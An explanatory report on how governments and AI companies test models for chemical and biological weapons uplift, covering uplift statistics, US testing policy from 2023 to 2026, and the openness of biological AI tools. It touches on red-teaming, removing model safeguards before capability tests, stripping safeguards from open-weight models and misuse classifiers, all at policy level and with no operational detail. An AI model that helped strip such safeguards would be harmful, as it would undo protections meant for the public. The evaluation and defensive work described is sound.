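# How governments assess AI models for chemical and biological threats, and how open biological AI research should be

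## What does it mean to assess an AI model for chemical or biological threat potential?

Assessing an AI model for chemical or biological threat potential means finding out whether, and how much, the model could help someone cause deliberate harm with a toxic chemical or a disease-causing organism. AI companies, academic groups and government institutes all do these assessments. The work is difficult because most of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Someone developing a vaccine and someone planning an attack may need much of the same biology, so a model that helps vaccine developers will probably be of some use to attackers too. Assessors therefore have to judge who the model would help, and how much more those people could do with it than without it.

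### The models and the worries

Developers train general-purpose AI models for a wide range of tasks. Examples include the models behind chatbots and agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Developers train biological AI models mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, for example, proposes new protein designs.

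The distinction between general-purpose models and specialised biological tools is useful, but the categories overlap. Some biological AI models can perform so many biological tasks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review backed by about 30 governments and international bodies, classifies them as general-purpose. Agents built on general-purpose models can also now operate the specialised tools, so someone who couldn't run a protein-design program themselves can ask for a design in plain English.

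One worry is that a general-purpose model might give novices abilities they lacked. Until recently, a person with no training who wanted to make a biological or chemical weapon had to spend years learning, and much of what they needed was practical know-how that people pick up in the laboratory and rarely write down. A model can explain, tailor its advice and help when something goes wrong. Because novices far outnumber experts, even a small change in what they can do might matter.

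The other worry is that AI could help experts, who can already do harm, cause worse harm. It might let them work faster, solve a problem that would have stopped them, or design something that does not exist in nature. Biological AI models are more relevant to this worry than to the first, because using a new design usually takes skill. Researchers still disagree about which worry deserves more weight. The risk from experts is also harder to study, since a direct test would mean asking skilled people to attempt what the assessment is meant to help prevent.

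### Uplift, and why small studies miss it

Both worries concern a difference between what people can do with AI and what they can do without it. The usual word for this is uplift: how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, typically the internet. The simplest measure is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

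Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents conflicting definitions. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, count any gain in human performance that comes from access to AI. The British government's testers have used the word specifically for studies of harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvements between one version of a model and the next, without human participants. Some researchers also report uplift as a ratio instead of a difference, which can give a very different impression. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 30% to 60% are both a doubling, but the first is an uplift of 1 percentage point and the second of 30.

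A small study can easily miss a real effect. Suppose that novices succeed at a harmless laboratory task 10% of the time with the internet alone and 20% of the time with a model as well, so the true uplift is 10 percentage points. A researcher recruits 40 people and gives half of them the model. On average, 2 of the 20 people without it and 4 of the 20 with it will succeed, but about one time in four, the group with the model will do no better than the other group by chance. A standard significance test, which asks whether chance alone could plausibly have produced a gap as large as the one observed, would detect the effect in only about 7 of every 100 such studies. The researcher would need roughly 200 people in each group to detect it in 80 of every 100.

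The few small studies that do detect the effect will also overstate it. With 20 people per group, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least 5 people, or 25 percentage points, which is two and a half times the true effect of 10 points.

Statisticians call a study's chance of detecting a real effect its power. Real studies have often had less power than the invented one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier uplift trials with only 8 to 10 participants. When a trial that small finds no significant difference, it is weak evidence that there is none. Large trials are expensive, and the standards proposed in *Principles and Guidelines* would make them more so. For a novel causal claim, they would require a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%, which would raise the number of people needed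 in the invented case to about 340 per group.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports on a pilot of a laboratory protocol with volunteers and concludes that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". It argues that regulators and designers learn more from a close description of how AI changes what people do than from a single yes or no. That is a fair point about learning from a pilot, but it fits less well with how companies now use the results, because deciding whether to release a model with extra protections is close to a yes-or-no question.

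### Four things that people confuse

News stories about "dangerous" models tend to run together several kinds of finding.

A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers often remove the model's safeguards first, to find out the most a user could get from it if those safeguards failed. Uplift studies are capability tests with human participants, while many other tests put questions to the model and grade its answers.

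A safeguard test measures whether a model and the filters around it refuse or block harmful requests while still allowing legitimate ones. A model can do very well on this test and still be highly capable without its safeguards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting test results, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn about developers who publish capability results only for models with safeguards. Such results make a model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody bypassed them.

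A threat assessment also considers who would want to do harm, which testing a model cannot reveal. That information comes from police work, intelligence and the study of past attacks, and it covers people's intentions, money, skill and patience. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which kinds of people they have in mind (novices or experts, individuals or small groups), because a test designed around one kind may be irrelevant to another.

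An estimate of overall risk needs all of the above and more. Risk depends roughly on how many people would try, how many of them could get a capable model and the necessary materials, how likely each would be to succeed, and how much harm would follow. Uplift changes the chance of success. If the uplift in the invented example carried over to a harmful task, the model would add ten successes for every hundred people who tried, and none if nobody tried. A high score on a biology test is therefore far from enough to forecast attacks, and the evidence is weakest on how test scores relate to attacks.

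### What the treaties ban, and why governments take part

Two treaties already outlaw biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production, acquisition, transfer, stockpiling and use of biological and toxin weapons. It has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Chemical Weapons Convention does much the same for chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any stocks they hold. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, by the OPCW, the body that implements the treaty, explains that a member that doubts another's compliance can request a surprise inspection, which the other cannot refuse. Both conventions allow peaceful research, and both require states to enforce the ban on people under their jurisdiction. A government therefore has a legal reason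 to care whether a product sold in its territory helps people break the ban.

The treaties also limit how anyone can test models. A researcher who measured how well a model helps people make a real weapon, or who published the results, could unintentionally violate the treaties or national security law. Researchers mostly use proxy tasks instead, which are harmless procedures that require similar skills. It may be difficult to judge how well a proxy represents the real task without knowing what the real task involves.

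The main argument for involving governments is that they have information, facilities and expertise that AI companies mostly lack. They hold information about threats, much of it classified, including what they know about other states' use of AI. They have secure facilities where staff can lawfully handle secret documents or dangerous materials, and they employ specialists who have spent their careers on defence against chemical and biological weapons. NSM-25, the US national security memorandum on AI of October 2024, therefore planned for classified evaluations, which are tests that use or produce information restricted by government secrecy rules.

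A test isn't necessarily sound because a government takes part in it. Researchers who had run uplift studies told McCaslin and colleagues that a study limited to people with security clearances may give misleading results, because those people can have much more expertise than the attackers they are meant to represent.

### The state of the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is still the fullest official summary. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group of more than 100 experts who contributed. The UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 nations each nominated someone to the report's advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the content, so it is not a statement of any government's policy.

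Assessments have found that general-purpose models matched or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that one model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released models with additional safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic explained that they had no definitive evidence that their models had reached the level of concern, but could not rule it out.

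Bengio's group was much less sure how this affects real risk. A recent Anthropic study had found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help on proxy tasks. Earlier studies, which used older models and few participants, had found small effects or none. Some experts argued that novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complicated procedures. Testers had also paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones.

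The review found that biological AI models were the less guarded of the two kinds. Researchers had used one to generate a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. One survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Another rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. However, many AI-made designs fail in laboratory tests.

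Two large studies of novices appeared in the same month as the review, with different results. Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory and found no significant difference between the groups in how many completed the core work, though so few in either group completed it that the trial had limited power. Both studies used models from 2025, which companies have since replaced with much more capable ones.

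Later news is more relevant to the worry about experts. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026). This is the company's own account, and "could support" is a broad phrase. The following month the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported the warning alongside results from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Its testers had found that models were better at answering biology questions but still had trouble completing a design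 task from start to finish.

### Why openness is part of the same problem

A company that learns from testing that its chatbot gives too much help with chemical or biological weapons can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. These measures don't work once the company has released the model with open weights, because anyone can then download its trained parameters, run them on their own machines and alter them. Users can remove the safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. For such a model, the capability test matters far more than the safeguard test, and it has to come before release.

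Public biological data raise the same difficulty, since a developer can train a new model on them. Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 RAND report on preventing AI-assisted biological attacks, thinks that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". She told Caitlin Owens of Axios, for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that open biological tools and data worry her team more than those that drug companies keep to themselves. The proposed remedy is managed access, in which only users who meet set conditions can get the most sensitive datasets. This would slow science, because biologists share data freely to help them cure diseases, and most of the people delayed by a restriction would be doing that work.

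Publishing test results can also be hazardous. A detailed account of what a model did well might guide people in misusing it, and publishing the questions spoils the test. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public tests online. But if developers publish too little, outsiders cannot tell a careful assessment from a careless one. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement alongside the results.

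## What did the 2024 US plan for classified testing require?

In October 2024 President Joe Biden ordered three agencies to write a plan by 22 May 2025 for classified tests of whether AI models could help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. The Energy Department had until 21 July 2025 to set up a pilot project with the people and facilities that such tests would need. Both orders appear in section 3.3 of National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which set no date for testing a model in this way. It is unclear whether the agencies finished the plan or started the pilot.

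### What came before the memorandum

*EO 14110*, an executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required his advisers to draft the national security memorandum. It also gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan tools for judging whether a model's outputs could amount to nuclear, chemical, biological or other threats. Companies had to report to the Commerce Department on any general-purpose model they trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Until official testing guidance existed, they had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the reporting threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

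The order required companies to report their own tests but not to give government testers access. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an apparent shift since then from AI safety towards AI security.

Biden's order also gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department finished its report in April 2024 and published it in late June. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the problems the report identified included AI companies' different approaches to safety and their "inconsistent access" to experts on chemical and biological threats. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office that wrote the report,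 told FedScoop that the leading companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

Several of the department's recommendations anticipated the classified plan. The department wanted the government to write standard questions for testing language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", although FedScoop could not tell what this would involve in practice. It also proposed training testers on specific threats if they passed background checks or held security clearances, and asked agencies to agree on what information in this area should be secret. The recommendations were not binding, and a spokesperson quoted in Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) said only that the office would "explore how to operationalize" them.

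### The nuclear precedent

When Biden signed the memorandum, the Energy Department had been running classified tests of a commercial model for six months. Specialists at its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, had been trying since April 2024 to get Claude 3 Sonnet to give out dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They later began testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings.

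After a year of tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. On hundreds of invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. For those figures to be consistent, nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful, whereas Anthropic describes nuclear conversations of any kind as rare in real traffic. When the company ran the classifier on real conversations, it flagged some harmless ones, including discussions of events in the Middle East.

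Anthropic argues in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) that the success of this arrangement shows "similar collaboration is possible in other sensitive areas". The procedure would probably carry over, since chemical and biological testers would also need secure computers, cleared staff and a way to tell a company what to fix without revealing secrets. The subject matter is less similar. US law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment someone produces it, but much of the biology that matters for weapons is in published journals and has peaceful uses. Testers would therefore first have to work out which parts of a test needed to be secret.

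### The roadmap and the pilot project

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) divided testing by type of risk and by whether the tests would be classified. It assigned unclassified testing to the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The table lists the main tasks, with the memorandum's deadlines converted from day counts to dates.

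| Risk | Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber (classified) | National Security Agency | Develop the ability to test models rapidly | 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological (classified and unclassified) | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Seek to develop the ability to test models rapidly | 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Complete initial evaluations of a model | 22 April 2025 |
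| Chemical and biological (classified) | Energy, Homeland Security and US AISI | Develop a roadmap for future evaluations | 22 May 2025 |
| Chemical and biological (classified) | Energy Department | Establish a pilot project | 21 July 2025 |
| Chemical, biological, cyber and others (unclassified) | US AISI | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two unreleased models, and issue guidance to developers | 22 April 2025 |

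Biden required much less on chemical and biological risks than on nuclear ones. For nuclear risks, the Energy Department had to finish its initial evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model at the right classification level. It had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after modifications that might make it more capable, and send the president an assessment at least once a year. The chemical and biological clauses contain no such terms. They required a plan, and then a pilot project to provide expertise and facilities "capable of conducting classified tests", so the department could have complied without testing any models.

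The memorandum listed four matters for the agencies to consider in the roadmap:

- The scope, scale and priority of the evaluations. The agencies would have to choose which models and which threats to test first, and how many tests to run.
- Safeguards to make sure that nobody mistook the evaluations and simulations for work on offensive weapons. A government laboratory that investigates whether AI can help make a biological weapon may look, from abroad, much like one that is trying to make one. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could settle the matter.
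- Safeguards for testing sensitive or classified information. A test question can reveal what a government knows or fears, and a model's correct answer might itself be something the government wants to keep secret.
- Sustainable ways of carrying out the evaluations. Biden did not elaborate, but companies replace their models so often that a single round of tests would soon be out of date.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) says the roadmap "will include" these four things. The memorandum itself says the roadmap "shall consider" them, which is a little weaker.

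The Energy Department has national laboratories where staff can handle classified material, and its nuclear testers had already worked with an AI company. Homeland Security was to supply information about threats, judge whether a proposed test was feasible, help interpret the results and advise on reducing the risks. US AISI knew how to test models and was the government's main point of contact with the companies that make them. The three agencies also had to consult the Defense Department.

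The memorandum put no single agency in charge of the roadmap. It said that the three agencies "shall coordinate" on it, whereas the Energy Department clearly led on nuclear risks. The department described its role the same way the day after Biden signed. *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) says the department will "lead" the nuclear testing and "coordinate" across the government on chemical and biological assessments. Sharing responsibility made sense because no agency had all the necessary knowledge, but it also meant that no single agency would be answerable if the work stalled.

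Section 3.3 did not give any agency the power to stop a company from releasing a model. If testers concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, US AISI was to send the developer the finding and any recommendations. Agencies that tested models also had to share their results with US AISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information, and US AISI had to report to the president at least once a year. A worrying result from a classified chemical or biological test could therefore have reached the White House, even though the chemical and biological clauses did not themselves require reporting.

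### The unclassified track

If companies cooperated, the open part of the plan required US AISI to pursue pre-release tests of at least two leading models within 180 days. The tests had to assess, among other things, whether the models could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons. US AISI had to give the results to the developers and the president's national security adviser before the models were released.

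Within the same 180 days, US AISI had to tell developers how to run their own tests, including how to measure abilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons. It already had a draft to build on, NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in July 2024 to meet a deadline in Biden's earlier order. The draft advises developers to work out how people might misuse a model before building it, measure that risk, protect the model from theft and delay its release until the risk is under control. US AISI published a second draft in January 2025, with new material on applying the advice to chemical and biological risks. The guidance was voluntary.

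NIST AI 800-1 mostly covers general-purpose models. US AISI's work on specialised models was at an earlier stage. In October 2024, it requested public comment on models that help to analyse, predict or generate chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. It asked how developers could assess and reduce the dangers of these models, and what might happen when people combined them with each other or with general-purpose AI. The comment period closed in early December.

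### What the joint tests found on biology

US AISI published two sets of biology results in late 2024, both from joint exercises with UK AISI. The models tested are long out of date, but the exercises show how the open track worked in practice.

The first model tested was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so testing had already begun by then. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes ran separate tests. The UK institute chose not to publish its biology findings, so the only public biology results are from the US institute.

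The American testers used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They used five of its eight categories, 1,166 questions in all, and compared the model's scores with those of PhD-level experts. For two of the categories, the testers also gave the model software for analysing biological data, because the experts had been free to use tools there.

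On questions about DNA and protein sequences, the model did slightly better than the experts when it had the software and significantly worse when it didn't. A tester who left out these few widely available tools would have badly underestimated what a user could get from the model. The model was about level with the experts on questions about tables, and clearly behind them on laboratory protocols, scientific figures and molecular cloning.

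The software made no clear difference to scores on the cloning questions, but there were only 33 of them, so the testers could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If a model gets half the questions right, the standard error of its score is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for the 600 questions in the sequence category.

The second model was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, US AISI reports that o1 performed about as well on biology as the best earlier model it was compared with, and that software again improved the scores, particularly on sequence questions. Experts from Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health helped with the biology tests. UK AISI again withheld its own results. The version of o1 the institutes tested had trouble using tools, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) caution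 in the o1 technical report that a version better adapted to tools might have scored higher.

These tests did not measure how much either model would help someone make a weapon. The Claude report states that the biology tests covered practical research tasks and left out knowledge of biological weapons. Its two publishers warn against taking the results to mean that a model is safe to release. They had only a short time with the model and spent much less on running it than it would have cost to pay a person for the same work, so a patient user might have got more out of it. They suggest following up with open-ended questions and studies of people doing real laboratory tasks. Neither exercise had a chemistry section. The memorandum allowed this omission because it called for tests on "biological and/or chemical weapons".

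US AISI seems to have tested enough models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and said in a March post that both institutes had tested it before release. With o1, that makes two tested models released between the signing of the memorandum and the April deadline. Anthropic also says it used the institutes' analysis in deciding what level of protection the model needed.

### Did the agencies deliver the roadmap and the pilot?

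It is not publicly known whether the agencies wrote the roadmap or the Energy Department set up the pilot. The memorandum required the agencies to share the roadmap with the national security adviser, but it did not require them to publish it or announce the pilot. The lack of an announcement is therefore only weak evidence that the work lapsed, since it could have gone ahead in secret.

Both deadlines fell after Trump took office, but the agencies still had to meet them. Trump's rescission of Biden's executive order did not cancel the memorandum, which stayed in force until he replaced it in June 2026. In November 2024, Axios reported that it was unclear whether the government's testing partnerships would survive the change of president. The nuclear partnership did, since NNSA and Anthropic began work on their classifier only after a year of testing. The public knows about that work largely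 because Anthropic chose to write about it.

The government also continued to fund chemical and biological tests. In April 2025 NIST invited contractors to build them in *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), and it recorded an award under the same title on 14 August. Those contracts could have gone ahead with or without a classified programme, so they do not show what happened to the roadmap or the pilot.

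## Who tests models for the US government now, and on what terms?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, leads the US government's testing of AI models for chemical and biological threats. Companies choose whether to let it test their models, and it cannot block a release. In June 2026 President Trump created a second system, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for models that are dangerously good at hacking. Three days later he cancelled the 2024 memorandum that had ordered work on classified chemical and biological tests. The public part of its replacement doesn't mention chemistry or biology, and outsiders cannot tell whether the classified part does.

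### From safety institute to CAISI

After Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January 2025, companies no longer had to report their test results to the Commerce Department. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) stayed open. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

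The White House confirmed this role a month later in its AI Action Plan. The plan recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of the most advanced models for national security risks, together with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The first item in its biosecurity section concerns suppliers of made-to-order DNA, as Hopkins sets out in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, but the section also recommends that CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions build tests and keep them up to date. Naming one leader was an improvement on Biden's memorandum, which had left three agencies to coordinate on chemical and biological testing, but the plan consisted of recommendations and set no deadlines.

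CAISI has few biologists or weapons specialists of its own to call on, and it borrows expertise through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. US AISI set up TRAINS in November 2024, a month after Biden signed the memorandum. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from these parts of government:

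- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's AI office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the main government funder of medical research.

They agreed to share specialists and facilities, develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments. They also planned red-teaming exercises, in which specialists act as malicious users. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part, though NIST did not list the newcomers.

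The founding members of TRAINS included all three agencies that Biden had told to write the classified roadmap. If they wrote it, TRAINS would have been the obvious place to do so.

### What companies have agreed to

CAISI has no legal power to demand a model, so its testing depends on agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026, bringing the total to five.

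NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public account of the terms. CAISI may test models before and after release and do research with the companies. By the time of the announcement, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. Developers often provide versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements are meant to inform the government and lead to "voluntary product improvements" by the companies.

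The agreements also "support testing in classified environments". This probably means that cleared staff can question a model inside a secure facility, using secret test items. The agreements go further than Lutnick's instructions of the year before, which gave CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations. They are also the best public sign that something like Biden's classified programme might still be possible. But NIST did not say whether any classified test had taken place, or how many of the 40 evaluations dealt with biology or chemistry.

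Meta was not among the five companies, although it had for years been the best-known American developer of open-weight models. Testing before release matters most for these models.

CAISI also gets help with designing tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests for AI developers, released a chemistry test it had made with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The two had been partners since February 2025 under an agreement that lets government and industry do joint research. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, which had been tested less than biology.

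Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely available ones. Scale therefore kept the questions private. Fenkell also said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, while Scale could build similar tests in any field that officials care about. This arrangement would suit a small agency if it had enough experts to judge a contractor's work.

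### The order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, EO 14409, that set up a separate route for testing models' cyber capabilities before release. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring advanced cyber capabilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They also had to set the score at which a model would become a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for the companies that make such models.

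According to Mingyan (Iris) Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government asks the developer of a covered model for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to anyone else. "Trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it next, followed by other customers. The order does not publicly define a covered model, because the threshold is classified, and it gives no public criteria for choosing the partners.

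CAISI had announced more than 40 evaluations four weeks before the order. That is hard to reconcile with the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation". For the first time, though, the president had ordered a review before release, with a fixed period and a threshold, and had given an intelligence agency the central role.

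Models enter the system by reaching a threshold for hacking ability. General-purpose models that excel at hacking are often strong at biology too, so this threshold may catch many of the models that a biological tester would want to see. Once the government has access to a model, it could presumably test it on other subjects. But the threshold would miss a biological AI model that designs proteins, however much that model could help an expert do harm. It would also miss a general-purpose model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking.

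### NSPM-11 and what it replaced

Trump signed the second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. Its stated aim is to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. In it, he criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for letting the government become dependent on single suppliers. A short clause rescinds Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, and its "associated guidance".

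The new memorandum does contain instructions about testing:

- The president's science adviser and the budget director had until 3 September 2026 to produce a plan for computing resources. It should include an "AI test range for national security use cases", if Congress provides the money.
- The defence secretary, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI, at whatever levels of classification are appropriate.
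- By the same date, defence, energy and intelligence officials were to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American models. These might include joint red-teaming exercises and help with vetting staff.
- A classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" was due by 3 September.

The test range and the standard methods have a different purpose from Biden's plan. They are meant to show whether a model is reliable, does what its operators tell it and keeps working under attack, which a general needs to know before using it. The memorandum defines several of these qualities in detail. A model might pass every test of them and still be very dangerous to a biosecurity official, who needs to know whether a stranger could use it to make a weapon. The red-teaming clause does not address this risk either, because its purpose is to secure American models against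 theft and copying.

Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, including the secretaries of defence, energy and homeland security. The list did not include the health secretary or the commerce secretary, who is responsible for CAISI.

### What is left of the 2024 plan

Public directives no longer require anyone to write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations, run a pilot project or send the president a yearly assessment of what models can do. The Energy Department also no longer has orders to test models for nuclear risks within 30 days of receiving them, although it may continue testing under its own authority.

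The institutions that Biden's plan would have used still exist. CAISI has its agreements, the national laboratories have their secure facilities, and the chemistry test shows that work on at least one of the two subjects continued after June. The agencies could carry out most of the 2024 plan now, but they could also drop it without missing a public deadline.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the classified annex contains orders on chemical and biological testing or deals entirely with military uses. If the agencies finished the roadmap in 2025, it is unclear whether it counted as "associated guidance" and lapsed with the memorandum. They may also have adopted its contents under another name. That the public text omits biology and chemistry is some evidence that they were not priorities for those who wrote it, but a document about sensitive threats would be expected to omit them anyway.

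### A framework that the public cannot read

The agencies finished the framework required by the June order at about the time it was due. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported this on 4 August, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. Officials explained the arrangements to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other developers at the White House the same day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials kept the document private and that smaller AI developers complained. Companies that weren't at the meeting could not easily find out what the government would expect of them.

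The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to hide the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold. It is harder to see why the procedure should be secret, including who decides, how long a review takes and what a developer can do if it disagrees. That secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the final framework covers anything besides hacking.

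### The accord of 29 September

Biology returned to a public document at the end of September, in an agreement that relies on the companies themselves. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company that trains and releases advanced models should have four layers of control:

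1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do during training and after release, including risks from "cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports.

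The accord therefore covers both biology and chemistry by name, which the public text of NSPM-11 does not. It also brings in Meta and Nvidia, neither of which was among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. (Microsoft, which does have one, did not sign.)

The accord's weakness is that the outside evaluator assesses whether a company's controls operate as intended, but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. An evaluator could truthfully report that a developer had run all its planned biology tests and passed the results to the board, even if the tests were too easy to reveal a danger. The accord also sets no level of biological or chemical capability at which a company must hold a model back.

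It also creates no legal duties, though it leaves open that laws or regulations might follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

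The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who tests or checks | Chemical and biological threats | What binds the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (2024 to 2026) | CAISI, with staff from other agencies | Part of CAISI's job, but the number of tests is not public | Agreements they chose to sign |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | Not part of the threshold, which concerns hacking | Nothing, as the framework is voluntary |
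| NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | Mainly defence and intelligence agencies | Absent from the public text; classified annex unknown | Contracts, if they sell to these agencies |
| Accord of 29 September 2026 | The companies and their outside auditors | Named among the risks to monitor | A "morally binding" promise |

### CAISI's money, staff and independence

By the autumn of 2026, CAISI was poorly equipped to do more. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Staff had left, and in April the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was running CAISI alongside his main job.

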